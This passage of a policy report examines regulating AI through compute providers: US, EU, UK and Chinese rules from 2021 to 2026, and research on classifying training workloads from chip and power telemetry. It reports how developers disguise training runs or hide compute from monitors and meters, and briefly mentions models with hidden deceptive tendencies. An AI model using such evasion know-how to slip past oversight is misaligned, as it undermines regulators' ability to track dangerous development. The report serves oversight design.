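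Mueller would regulate particular applications instead. For instance, a bank that used AI to assess loans would follow rules about lending, whatever computers the AI ran on. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this could easily be more burdensome than regulating developers. They cite HB 1709, a Texas bill under active consideration until March 2025, which would have required impact assessments for AI systems that affected decisions about jobs, loans and other services. Because social networks use algorithms to choose who sees a job advertisement, a company might have needed an assessment merely to post one. Rules about uses also offer little protection against a model with a hidden tendency to deceive its users, since the users are the people least able to detect it.

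### Gains that training rules miss

A developer or user can make a finished model more capable without training a bigger one. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, describe three ways to do so:

- An *inference gain* comes from letting the model compute for longer, or try a problem many times.
- A *systems gain* comes from tools and *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model work in repeated steps, keep notes or divide a task among copies of itself.
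- An *asset gain* comes from something the developer never had, such as a government's secret list of software flaws.

Google's Big Sleep system is an example of a systems gain. It combined a language model with tools for reading and testing code, and found a previously unknown security flaw. Other groups have built similar systems at modest cost, and once someone publishes a good scaffold, anyone can copy it. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, conclude that a developer can't anticipate everything people will do with its model, so testing before release will miss some dangers.

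The same gains weaken any rule with a training threshold. *Beyond Training* gives an example in which a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons for longer. If Marlow had trained the second model, it would have used 1 percent of the threshold, and its provider would not have asked for any documents.

However, a compute provider can detect some of these gains. Longer reasoning uses more chip-hours, which the provider meters in the same way as training. Billing records would therefore show the heavy use of a customer who ran a rented model at enormous length, even though no training rule applied. They wouldn't show scaffolding or secret data, except through any extra computing these caused. They also wouldn't reveal a criminal who uses a developer's own AI service, because the provider sees only the developer's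 account.

*Beyond Training* notes that the companies that rent out training clusters also run inference, so the case for using them as intermediaries also applies to inference. However, they would have to deal with many small automated requests instead of a few big contracts. Goemans and colleagues doubt that any one signal would be enough, and suggest combining several. A provider would examine particular logs only if an automated check had flagged dangerous content, the customer's use of inference had jumped, and the customer's verified business didn't explain the jump. The legal and commercial doubts about monitoring inference would remain.

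Entity-based rules cope well with gains made by the developer, since they cover its scaffolding and internal projects as well as its models, but they don't cover outsiders who add scaffolding to a downloaded model. Goemans and colleagues list this as one of the main limits of regulating companies, along with the danger that licences would protect established firms and that safety procedures would become form-filling. They would keep rules for models, add rules for companies, systems and cloud providers, and invest in resilience to harms the rules don't prevent.

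### Where the camps disagree

Everyone in this debate agrees that a bill shows roughly how much compute a customer bought, but not whether the customer's model is safe. They disagree about whether the provider can tell a dangerous job from a harmless one without reading the customer's code. Requiring developers to report as well would resolve much of that disagreement. The developer would describe the model and its test results, the provider would confirm the chip-hours, and a regulator would look for a mismatch. But the regulator would have no developer's report to compare with the bill if a customer didn't file one, or if somebody misused a downloaded model on a few rented chips.

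They also disagree about whether dangerous work has to pass through a large provider at all. The factual answer depends on the danger and will change as models get more efficient. Combining the controls doesn't settle the question, but it makes the answer matter less for most of the camps. If customer checks only have to give defenders more time, each developer who avoids the large providers makes the checks somewhat less useful. Scher and colleagues think one such developer could be fatal, even with better email filters and safer hospitals.

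Trust is a harder problem, and combining controls can make it worse. Amazon would be checking Anthropic, which it partly owns, and Google would be reporting on its competitors' training runs while conducting its own. Entity-based rules have a similar weakness, since developers write their own reports and SB 53 no longer provides for audits. A second account of a training run is useful if it comes from a company with different interests, but it adds almost nothing when the developer owns its cluster, as SpaceXAI does, because both accounts come from the same company. Licences for providers and for developers would also both favour the largest firms, leading to the concentration of power that Mueller, Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

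A government could adopt SB 53, customer checks and a large resilience programme without contradicting itself. Customer checks don't stop anyone from publishing a model's weights, and hospitals can repair their systems however the law regulates cloud companies. But a government could not combine MIRI's treaty with resilience as Narayanan and Kapoor understand it, because they want capable models to be widely available so that defenders can use them, and the treaty would ban training new ones above 10²⁴ FLOP.

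## What governments have required of compute providers, 2021 to 2026

The United States has come closest to writing customer checks into law, but most of its attempts have failed. Its main current rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and is meant to stop companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo from renting large amounts of American computing power abroad. Apart from ordinary sanctions law, no federal rule requires a provider to ask an American developer who owns it or why it wants a huge cluster.

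### Identity checks for foreign cloud customers

The first attempt to regulate compute providers was aimed at foreign hackers and didn't mention AI. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), on his last full day in office, after the discovery of the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers linked to Russia broke into US government networks. Trump wrote in the order that foreign hackers rented American servers, then moved to others and destroyed the evidence before investigators could obtain the records.

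The order gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules for American companies that sold infrastructure as a service. These companies would have to verify the identity of every foreign customer and record the customer's name, address, national identification number, means of payment and the IP addresses used to log in. The order set no compute threshold and covered even free trials. Commerce could exempt providers that followed good security practices. It could also impose "special measures", such as making providers refuse accounts to a particular foreigner or to people in a country where many hackers rented servers.

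An order like this places duties on a government department, and providers have no duties under it until the department issues final rules. Commerce didn't publish a full proposal until January 2024, two and a half years late. Allison and Triolo (2024) say in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* that industry objections had stalled the work early in the Biden administration.

Concern about AI revived the plan for identity checks in October 2023, when President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on AI safety. The order extended the checks to foreign resellers of American cloud services (Arnold & Porter, 2024) and directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large AI models. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the reporting requirement would cover models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and were trained on a cluster above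 a certain size.

The proposal that followed, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), combined the two orders. (The bureau, usually called BIS, is the part of Commerce that runs export controls.) Each provider would have had to set up a customer identification programme and find out who the beneficial owners of its foreign customers were. When it learned that a foreign customer was going to train a large model, it would also have had to tell the government:

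- how much compute the run would probably use
- when it would start and finish
- what was known about the model
- how well the customer protected its systems, including any past breaches.

A provider could supply the first of these from its own records. Allison and Triolo point out that for the last two it would mostly have had to rely on the customer's answers, and they doubt whether the information would have been enough for officials to judge the danger. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the reporting duty covered models that could help with malicious hacking, but that Commerce would set the technical definition of such models later. A broad definition could have covered every sufficiently large model.

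The checks would have had a wide reach, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the world market for this kind of cloud service. But the checks would have applied only to foreigners, so an American company could have trained the same model on the same machines without any report from its provider. Egan and Heim proposed using the size of the computing job to decide whom to check instead.

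Commerce accepted comments until April 29, 2024, and meant to finish the rule that year. Providers would then have had another year to set up their programmes, according to Mondaq (2024). Commerce had not issued a final rule when Biden left office in January 2025, and Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks rest on Trump's own 2021 order, which he didn't revoke, so Commerce could still revive that half of the proposal. Commerce is not known to have issued a final rule since, and it is unclear whether it has formally withdrawn the proposal. In practice the proposal is dormant, and no provider has had to comply with it.

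### Reports on large clusters, and California's veto

Executive Order 14110 also came closer than any other American measure to the register of clusters that MIRI wants. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large cluster, whatever their nationality, had to report its location and total computing power to Commerce. The order provisionally defined such a cluster as a set of machines in one data centre, connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers, or 50,000 using 8-bit numbers.

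Unlike the customer checks, the reporting requirement could take effect without a full set of regulations. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. In January 2024, the White House announced that it was using the act to compel reports from developers of the most powerful systems. In September, the Commerce Department proposed making developers and cluster owners report every quarter. It never finished that rule either, and the reporting requirement ended when Trump revoked Biden's order.

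California's legislature tried to go further. SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024, was mainly a safety law for AI developers, but it also put duties on anyone operating a cluster of about the size in Biden's order. These duties applied when a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, which generally meant one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute. The operator would have had to:

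- collect the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- log the internet addresses used for access
- keep the records for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run its models.

This is close to what Heim and colleagues proposed, and it applied to both American and foreign customers. But the definition of a cluster left a large gap. Marlow, the imaginary customer with a hidden owner, could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 120 days on the 24,000 H100s it used. If its provider had only 40,000 linked chips, the site would have been too small to count as a cluster under SB 1047, and Marlow could have trained a covered model there without any check by the provider.

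Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that it targeted only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He didn't specifically criticise the cluster duties. When the legislature tried again the next year with SB 53, it kept the duties on developers but left out cluster operators.

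### Approved data centres and the AI Diffusion Rule

The US used its control over chips to get information from foreign data centres. Exporters needed a licence for each sale of advanced chips to certain countries. From October 2, 2024, a data-centre operator could apply to become a "validated end user" and receive chips without separate licences. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) detailed information about their customers, security and compliance procedures. The host country's government also had to promise that the technology would be safe there.

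This scheme did take effect, but it was voluntary. Operators disclosed their customers in exchange for quicker chip deliveries, and those that disliked the terms could keep applying for individual licences. The scheme let BIS review some foreign data centres before their chips arrived, when it could still withhold approval.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have built a worldwide system around such approvals. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) a few days before Biden left office. It required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with generous exceptions for the closest US allies and a near-ban for countries under an arms embargo. Most other countries received quotas. The rule also controlled exports of the unpublished weights of some advanced models.

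BIS measured the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), its score for chip speed. A country in the middle group could import chips with a combined TPP of 790,000,000, which Perkins Coie equates to about 50,000 high-end chips. The country could double its quota by giving the US certain assurances.

For compute providers, the approvals mattered more than the quotas. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe two kinds, "universal" and "national". A company from the US or certain allied countries could get universal approval and build data centres in most of the world without further permission. A company from elsewhere could get national approval for particular places. Universal approval came with limits on location. An American company with this approval would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the US, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country of the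 middle group. Hyperscalers would therefore have helped keep most of the world's AI computing in friendly countries.

The rule became law on January 13, 2025, but companies didn't have to comply until May 15 (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Chip companies and governments that didn't want a quota protested, and on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The same day, BIS warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew that a customer headquartered in China would use their chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

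BIS sent a replacement for the Diffusion Rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The Diffusion Rule stayed on the books, unenforced, for 22 months, until BIS rescinded it in November 2026.

### How renting escaped the chip controls

By 2026, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy advanced American chips for its subsidiary in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) reminded exporters of this in May, explaining that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and still applied after that rule was abandoned. But the subsidiary could rent the same chips from a Malaysian data centre. BIS had decided in 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud was outside its export controls, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm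 Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The US had meanwhile relaxed one of its controls on sales. In a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) agreed to consider individual applications to export chips to China if they had a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. Nvidia's H200 qualifies. The buyer had to have procedures for checking its own customers, to avoid giving unauthorised users remote access. The US was thus trying to make Chinese companies control who used American chips, though American inspectors would find it hard to visit those companies' premises.

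### The rule in force since November 19, 2026

In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed off much of the access to advanced chips through rental. It attached a condition to the chips, whose export the bureau already controlled, rather than regulating cloud computing as such. Anyone exporting advanced chips, or moving them between or within foreign countries, now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to give certain customers a "significant" volume of computing power.

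Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, the export-control list of countries under a US arms embargo. The list has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described the rule as restricting data centres in those countries, but the official text applies to data centres "wherever located". The rule therefore covers data centres in any country except the US if the customer is one of these companies.

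(The text calls the technology "Super Intelligence" or "SI" throughout, because a recent executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government documents. It means ordinary AI chips and models, and has nothing to do with the superintelligence that MIRI wants to prevent.)

#### The 12,000,000 TPP threshold

Computing power counts as significant above a combined TPP of 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is roughly its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it uses. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

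989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP.

It scores the same on 8-bit numbers, because it handles twice as many of them per second. The threshold in H100s is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

If a customer kept 760 H100s busy for a year (about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) at 34 percent of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, it would perform

760 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.34 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and half of top speed, which would make the total about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On the lower figure, a Chinese company renting just under the threshold could match the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 in four or five months, but would need about 12 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer chips have higher scores, so fewer of them are needed to reach the threshold, about 330 for Nvidia's B200.

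The threshold is much lower than those in the American safety measures. Biden's order required owners to report a cluster only if it was at least 65 to 130 times as powerful, depending on the number format.

The new threshold measures how fast a customer could compute at any one time, whereas the one in Egan and Heim's scheme counts a customer's total use. If Marlow's ultimate parent had been in Shenzhen and its machines in Malaysia, Marlow's first rental of 4,000 H100s would have been more than five times the new threshold. The provider would have known this before switching on the machines. The drawback of this simple measure is that the rule also covers customers who rent 1,000 chips to run a chatbot and never train a model.

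#### Linked data centres

An operator can't stay below the threshold by splitting one customer's chips between linked data centres. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that "linked" data centres count as one. Data centres are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. If a Chinese customer has 500 H100s in Johor and 400 in a linked site in Singapore, its total is about 14.2 million TPP, and the operator's chips need a licence.

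Sites without such links appear to count separately. A customer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and have nine times the threshold in total, with no single data centre above it. The customer ordinarily couldn't train one large model across all ten sites, but could run many copies of a finished one. Morrison Foerster advise companies to address the threshold and the counting method in their comments, and suggest that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

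#### What an exporter or data centre has to know

The duty depends on knowledge, which export law defines broadly to include awareness of a high probability that something is true. Officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to find out, so a chip seller can't protect itself by not asking who will use the chips. BIS expects exporters and data centres to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect ownership by people in the listed countries.

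In effect, this is a customer check with penalties under export law. Like other customer checks, it is vulnerable to forged documents. An operator that asked sensible questions and received convincing forgeries might not have knowledge in the legal sense, and the shipment would then break no rule.

The duty also applies after a chip is sold. Suppose an operator in Malaysia bought 2,000 H100s for European customers and later agrees to rent 1,000 of them to a subsidiary of a Chinese company. The operator then needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand. It also cannot use the usual exemption for foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts.

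BIS will decide licence applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, don't need a licence. Because of this exemption, the operator has to know whether the customer's thousand chips are really running a recommender system, as well as who owns the customer.

#### Existing services and comments

A data centre that already provided this much computing to a covered customer before the rule was published has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. If it continues without one after that, it would "face future export restrictions", which presumably means trouble buying more American chips. That threat is serious mainly for operators that want to expand. Morrison Foerster also think some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged, because operators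 could reasonably have relied on the bureau's old position that renting wasn't an export.

BIS issued the 132-page rule as "interim final," so it took effect without the usual consultation. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS can revise the rule afterwards, but companies must comply in the meantime.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements, so an American hyperscaler can build in Malaysia much more easily than a Malaysian competitor can.

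#### What the rule leaves out

The rule appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the US, because a sale to a data centre in Virginia is not an export. BIS describes the rule's purpose as controlling access through data centres in other countries. The Remote Access Security Act would fill this gap by letting Commerce control remote access wherever the chips are. The House of Representatives passed one version in 2024, which lapsed in the Senate, and another by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The second version had apparently not become law by early December. Commerce has meanwhile achieved much of the bill's purpose without new legislation.

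### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The EU regulates advanced AI through developers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission and document the compute it used. The act doesn't require the company that rented out the machines to confirm the figure or check the customer. Cloud and data-centre companies have separate duties to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must also report their energy use. Sastry and colleagues estimate about 1.25 kilowatts per H100 chip, so a site with 400 of them would have to report, but the reports don't identify customers.

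Britain doesn't require compute providers to check their AI customers either. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to which Alex Sobel proposed his shutdown amendment, would bring data centres of 1 megawatt or more under cyber-security regulation. One megawatt is enough for about 800 H100s, almost the same as the American threshold. The threshold would be 10 megawatts, or about 8,000 H100s, for a data centre that a company runs only for itself.

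China has the widest identity checks. Its 2022 law against telecom and online fraud requires companies that provide cloud services or host servers to obtain each customer's real identity and to refuse service to anyone who won't give it. The law has no compute threshold, so it covers a student renting one chip as well as a developer renting 10,000. China's 2023 rules on generative AI place their safety duties on companies that offer AI services to the public, and China seems to have no rule requiring cloud companies to report large training runs.

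### Which measures have survived

The American measures had different purposes, and some had several. According to Allison and Triolo, the January 2024 proposal was meant to hinder foreign hackers, stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip controls, and give the government information about dangerous new models.

| US measure | Main purpose | Who had the duty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
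| Executive Order 13984 (2021) | Stopping foreign hackers | Cloud companies, once Commerce issued rules | No final rules |
| Cluster reports under Executive Order 14110 (2023) | AI safety and national security | Owners of very large clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Customer-identification proposal (January 2024) | All three purposes above | Cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Never took force |
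| California's SB 1047 (2024) | AI safety | Cluster operators | Vetoed |
| Approved foreign data centres (October 2024) | Keeping chips from rivals | Operators that chose to apply | Took effect |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Keeping chips and model weights from rivals | Chip exporters and data-centre operators | Never enforced, then rescinded |
| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | Keeping computing power from rivals | Chip exporters and foreign data centres | In force |

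The two measures that took lasting effect were both meant to keep computing power from foreign rivals. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule as protection for "America's lead in the AI race" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). BIS also cites weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, which would worry a safety advocate too, but BIS is concerned with what hostile states might do with AI. The rule wouldn't apply to an American company that trained a model with the same dangerous abilities.

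Measures with foreign targets have also failed. The Diffusion Rule was aimed at rivals, but it failed because it put quotas on friendly countries and limits on American companies. The 2021 order was aimed at foreign hackers, but providers resisted it because they would have had to identify every foreign customer, however small. The November rule, by contrast, puts most of its burden on foreign data centres and on customers with little political influence in Washington.

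California and the EU also still have AI safety rules, but these apply to developers. Compute providers have no general duty to use their billing records for AI safety.

US law also makes it easier to restrict foreign rivals than American developers. Congress gave the Commerce Department lasting power over exports in 2018, and its export-control bureau, BIS, could use that power to change the rules for foreign data centres within days. BIS can't use it on an American developer renting chips in Texas. A president could require reports on such customers under the Defense Production Act, as Biden did, but the next president could quickly cancel the requirement.

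## Can a provider tell what its customers are computing?

To apply the November 2026 rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems, an operator has to know what its customer's chips are running. It normally can't look at the customer's programs or data, so it has to rely on outward signs, such as how much electricity the chips use and how much traffic passes between them.

### What a provider sees

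Heim and colleagues sorted these signs into levels, drawing on providers' privacy policies and on interviews with six commercial providers.

| Level | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, address, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Only by changing the work, probably at a cost in speed |
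| Chip | How busy the processor and its memory are | Some do | Only by changing the work, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code and data | The program, the training data, the model's settings | No | – |

Billing records are the hardest to falsify, but they reveal little about what the customer is computing. A bill for 24,000 chips would look the same whether the customer used them to train a model or to answer chatbot users' questions. Readings from the cluster and its chips reveal more. Providers already use these readings to find faults and improve their services, and could use them for regulation without opening a customer's files. Providers generally open those files only when the customer permits it, when the law requires it, or when they need to keep the cluster working.

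### Counting how much a customer has used

*Compute accounting* is easier than identifying the work. The provider multiplies peak speed, utilisation, time and the number of chips, as in Marlow's case.

If a customer achieves 34 percent of an H100's top speed on 16-bit numbers for 90 days, or 7.78 × 10⁶ seconds, the number of chips it needs to reach 10²⁶ FLOP is

10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.34 × 7.78 × 10⁶) ≈ 38,000.

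Heim and colleagues give a figure of about 60,000 chips for the same total, period and utilisation, which implies a peak speed of about 630 trillion operations per second per chip, instead of 989 trillion. A provider that assumed this lower speed would record about 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a customer who had used 10²⁶. Regulators would therefore need to publish a speed for each chip model.

The number format matters even more. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast, so a customer who could train entirely with them would need only 19,000 chips. A provider can't tell the format from a bill, but it can work out the most computing the customer could have done. Even at full speed, a customer with fewer than about 6,500 H100s could not have reached 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days with either format. A provider can rule out nearly all its customers this way without measuring anything.

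Electricity use is a poorer measure of compute, and it matters mainly when a regulator doesn't trust the owner of the machines, such as a developer with its own cluster. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much computing such an owner could hide from a perfect power meter. The energy a chip uses per operation varies with the number format and the voltage, among other things, so the same electricity use could correspond to different amounts of computing.

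Kimpson and colleagues took their measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. One schedule they tested hid at least 41 percent. The worst case fell to 5.9 percent if inspectors could rerun the declared work and knew the chip's operating conditions.

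Even 5.9 percent is a lot of computation on a big cluster. At full speed, 10,000 H100s could perform 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. If the A100 result also held for H100s, the cluster's owner could hide about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than four times the limit in MIRI's proposed treaty.

### Telling training from other work

*Workload classification* means judging what kind of task a computer is running without reading the task's code or data. Most legal thresholds count only the compute used in training, so regulators mainly want to distinguish training from inference.

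Inference runs data through the model in one direction, a step called a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight, and then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, so training takes about three times as much computing as inference for the same amount of text. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together, pause to exchange results and start again about once a second, with little traffic to the internet. Inference is usually less regular because users send their requests at different times.

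Number formats are a less reliable clue to whether a customer is training a model or running inference. Developers have trained large language models with 8-bit numbers, as Scher and Thiergart (2025) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, so a workload that uses low-precision numbers is not necessarily inference.

In an early test, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) gave researchers recordings of 3,430 labelled jobs from a computing centre at MIT, covering ten types of neural network. According to Heim and colleagues, classifiers distinguished the types with 95 percent accuracy, but they were not asked to distinguish training from inference. The people who assembled the data had run most of the jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers would use.

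*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether readings from Nvidia chips can distinguish AI training from other computing, as regulators would need to do. The researchers took nine readings a second, including power, temperature and memory use, which the chips supply without slowing down. They recorded about 1,400 runs of 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 others (16 according to a table in the paper), such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The runs used nine chip models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200.

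Their classifier consists of 400 decision trees that vote on each recording. It was right 98.2 percent of the time, identifying 98.9 percent of training workloads and wrongly flagging 3.06 percent of other workloads. When the researchers trained it on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, it was right more than 99 percent of the time. A provider might not need a new classifier for each new chip.

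Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, took measurements from outside a single H200 chip by clamping a probe around its power cables. They made 930 recordings of 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads, taking 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

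Readings from an external probe are harder to fake than those from the chip's own counters. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with privileged control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress those counters. This is a serious problem if a developer reports on its own cluster, and could be one if a customer rents whole machines and installs its own operating system. It isn't a problem if the provider controls the host and the customer controls only its own programs.

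### Checking work against a declaration

These classifiers had to learn what training looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tested a monitor that learned only from examples of permitted work and flagged anything else. The experiment used one H200 and a model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Kimpson recorded the chip's supply current for 23.4 hours, but the monitor learned only from the recordings of inference and idling.

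The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. The monitor observed less than half an hour of inference, which is too little to tell whether it would raise no false alarms in normal service or several an hour.

The method also depends on a trustworthy recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. An inspector would quickly notice that fault. A recording that secretly included some training was worse, because the monitor could then miss hidden training without any sign that it was failing. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor by running training themselves.

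An alarm means only that the chip is doing something its operator didn't declare. That could be enough under a treaty that required operators to declare all their work. A cloud provider would find the alarm much harder to use, since a customer who tried new software every day would keep setting it off.

### From eight chips to tens of thousands

None of these experiments used more than eight chips at once, whereas a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes tens of thousands. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied the power use of a whole data centre, but they had to simulate it because companies don't share such measurements. They looked for the regular rise and fall in power as chips compute and pause. Their detector caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and needed only two power readings a second.

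In some ways, training should be easier to recognise on a large cluster. Kimpson and colleagues found that the rhythm of training changed the power of a single busy chip by only about 0.4 percent. The change is much larger when thousands of chips pause together. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on protecting data centres from such swings, reports that a large cluster may shed 80 to 95 percent of its load in a fraction of a second. Traffic between chips also helps to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that ran on several chips, a higher share than on single chips.

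However, big power swings can damage equipment and destabilise the grid, so operators try to remove them. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes smoothing software that completely removed the pulses on a very large training cluster. A regulator watching the main power meter would lose the signal even though the operator was not trying to hide anything. Some inference also resembles training. For example, a developer testing a finished model on a huge batch of questions may repeat the same steps at regular intervals.

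The laboratory results are good evidence that training leaves recognisable traces, but the error rates could be quite different on a cluster of 50,000 chips that smooths its power draw and serves several customers. Providers could measure those rates by testing classifiers on their own clusters. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers with similar machines pool their labelled data.

The results could also become outdated as AI development changes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their methods converge. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model generates many answers and the developer adjusts its weights according to how good they are, so a large part of the training consists of inference. Heavy inference can also make a finished model more capable, so a provider that correctly labels a workload as inference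 could still miss a gain in capability.

### When customers disguise their work

All four of the 2026 studies also tested training that somebody had disguised as other work.

| Study | Equipment | Disguised training detected |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Up to 8 chips | 95.2% on average for unfamiliar disguises; 43–87% for those designed with inside knowledge of the classifier |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1 chip | At least 99% for three unfamiliar disguises; 48–88% for a fourth |
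| Kimpson | 1 chip | At least 99.9% of five-second recordings, for five disguises |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | For the most effective disguise, 27% of five-minute observations, but 87% of runs over a full day |

When Rahman and Tajdari gave an evader the details of their latest classifier, the worst detection rate fell to 6 percent. The rate recovered after they retrained the classifier on examples of the new disguises. A provider would therefore need to keep its classifier secret and update it often.

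Kimpson's 99.9 percent is less impressive than it looks, because the tests used no disguises adapted to the monitor and left out the one that had worked best in earlier studies. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection of their hardest disguise to at least 98 percent by adding a rule written for that disguise, so the result doesn't show how well the system would detect a new one.

Disguising a training run is expensive, however. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, it reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. If it slowed training as much on a large cluster, the run that Heim and Egan priced at $350 million would cost about $490 million to $1.1 billion. In small-scale training, the most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found required 93 percent more compute to produce an equally good model. The customer would have to buy the extra compute from the provider, and the larger bill would attract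 attention. A commercial developer would rarely pay so much to avoid filing a report, but a government with a secret project might.

### Why most alarms could be false

Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if providers have to report suspicious customers to a regulator. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 workloads, and 10 of them are training runs that must be reported by law. Its classifier misses 5 percent of the reportable runs and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other workloads. The provider could check all 10,000 workloads, or use its billing records to find the 50 largest and check only those. The table assumes that all 10 reportable runs are among those 50.

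| | All 10,000 workloads | The 50 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 | 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 |
| False alarms | 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500 | 40 × 0.05 = 2 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 98% | 17% |

The classifier is quite helpful when the provider selects by size, but almost useless otherwise. For at least half its alarms to be correct without that selection, it could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless workload in a thousand. Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate was about thirty times that.

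Selecting by size doesn't help with missed runs. If the errors are independent, the provider has only a 60 percent chance of catching all 10 reportable runs (0.95¹⁰). Selecting by size also excludes small but dangerous models and customers who split a large run between providers.

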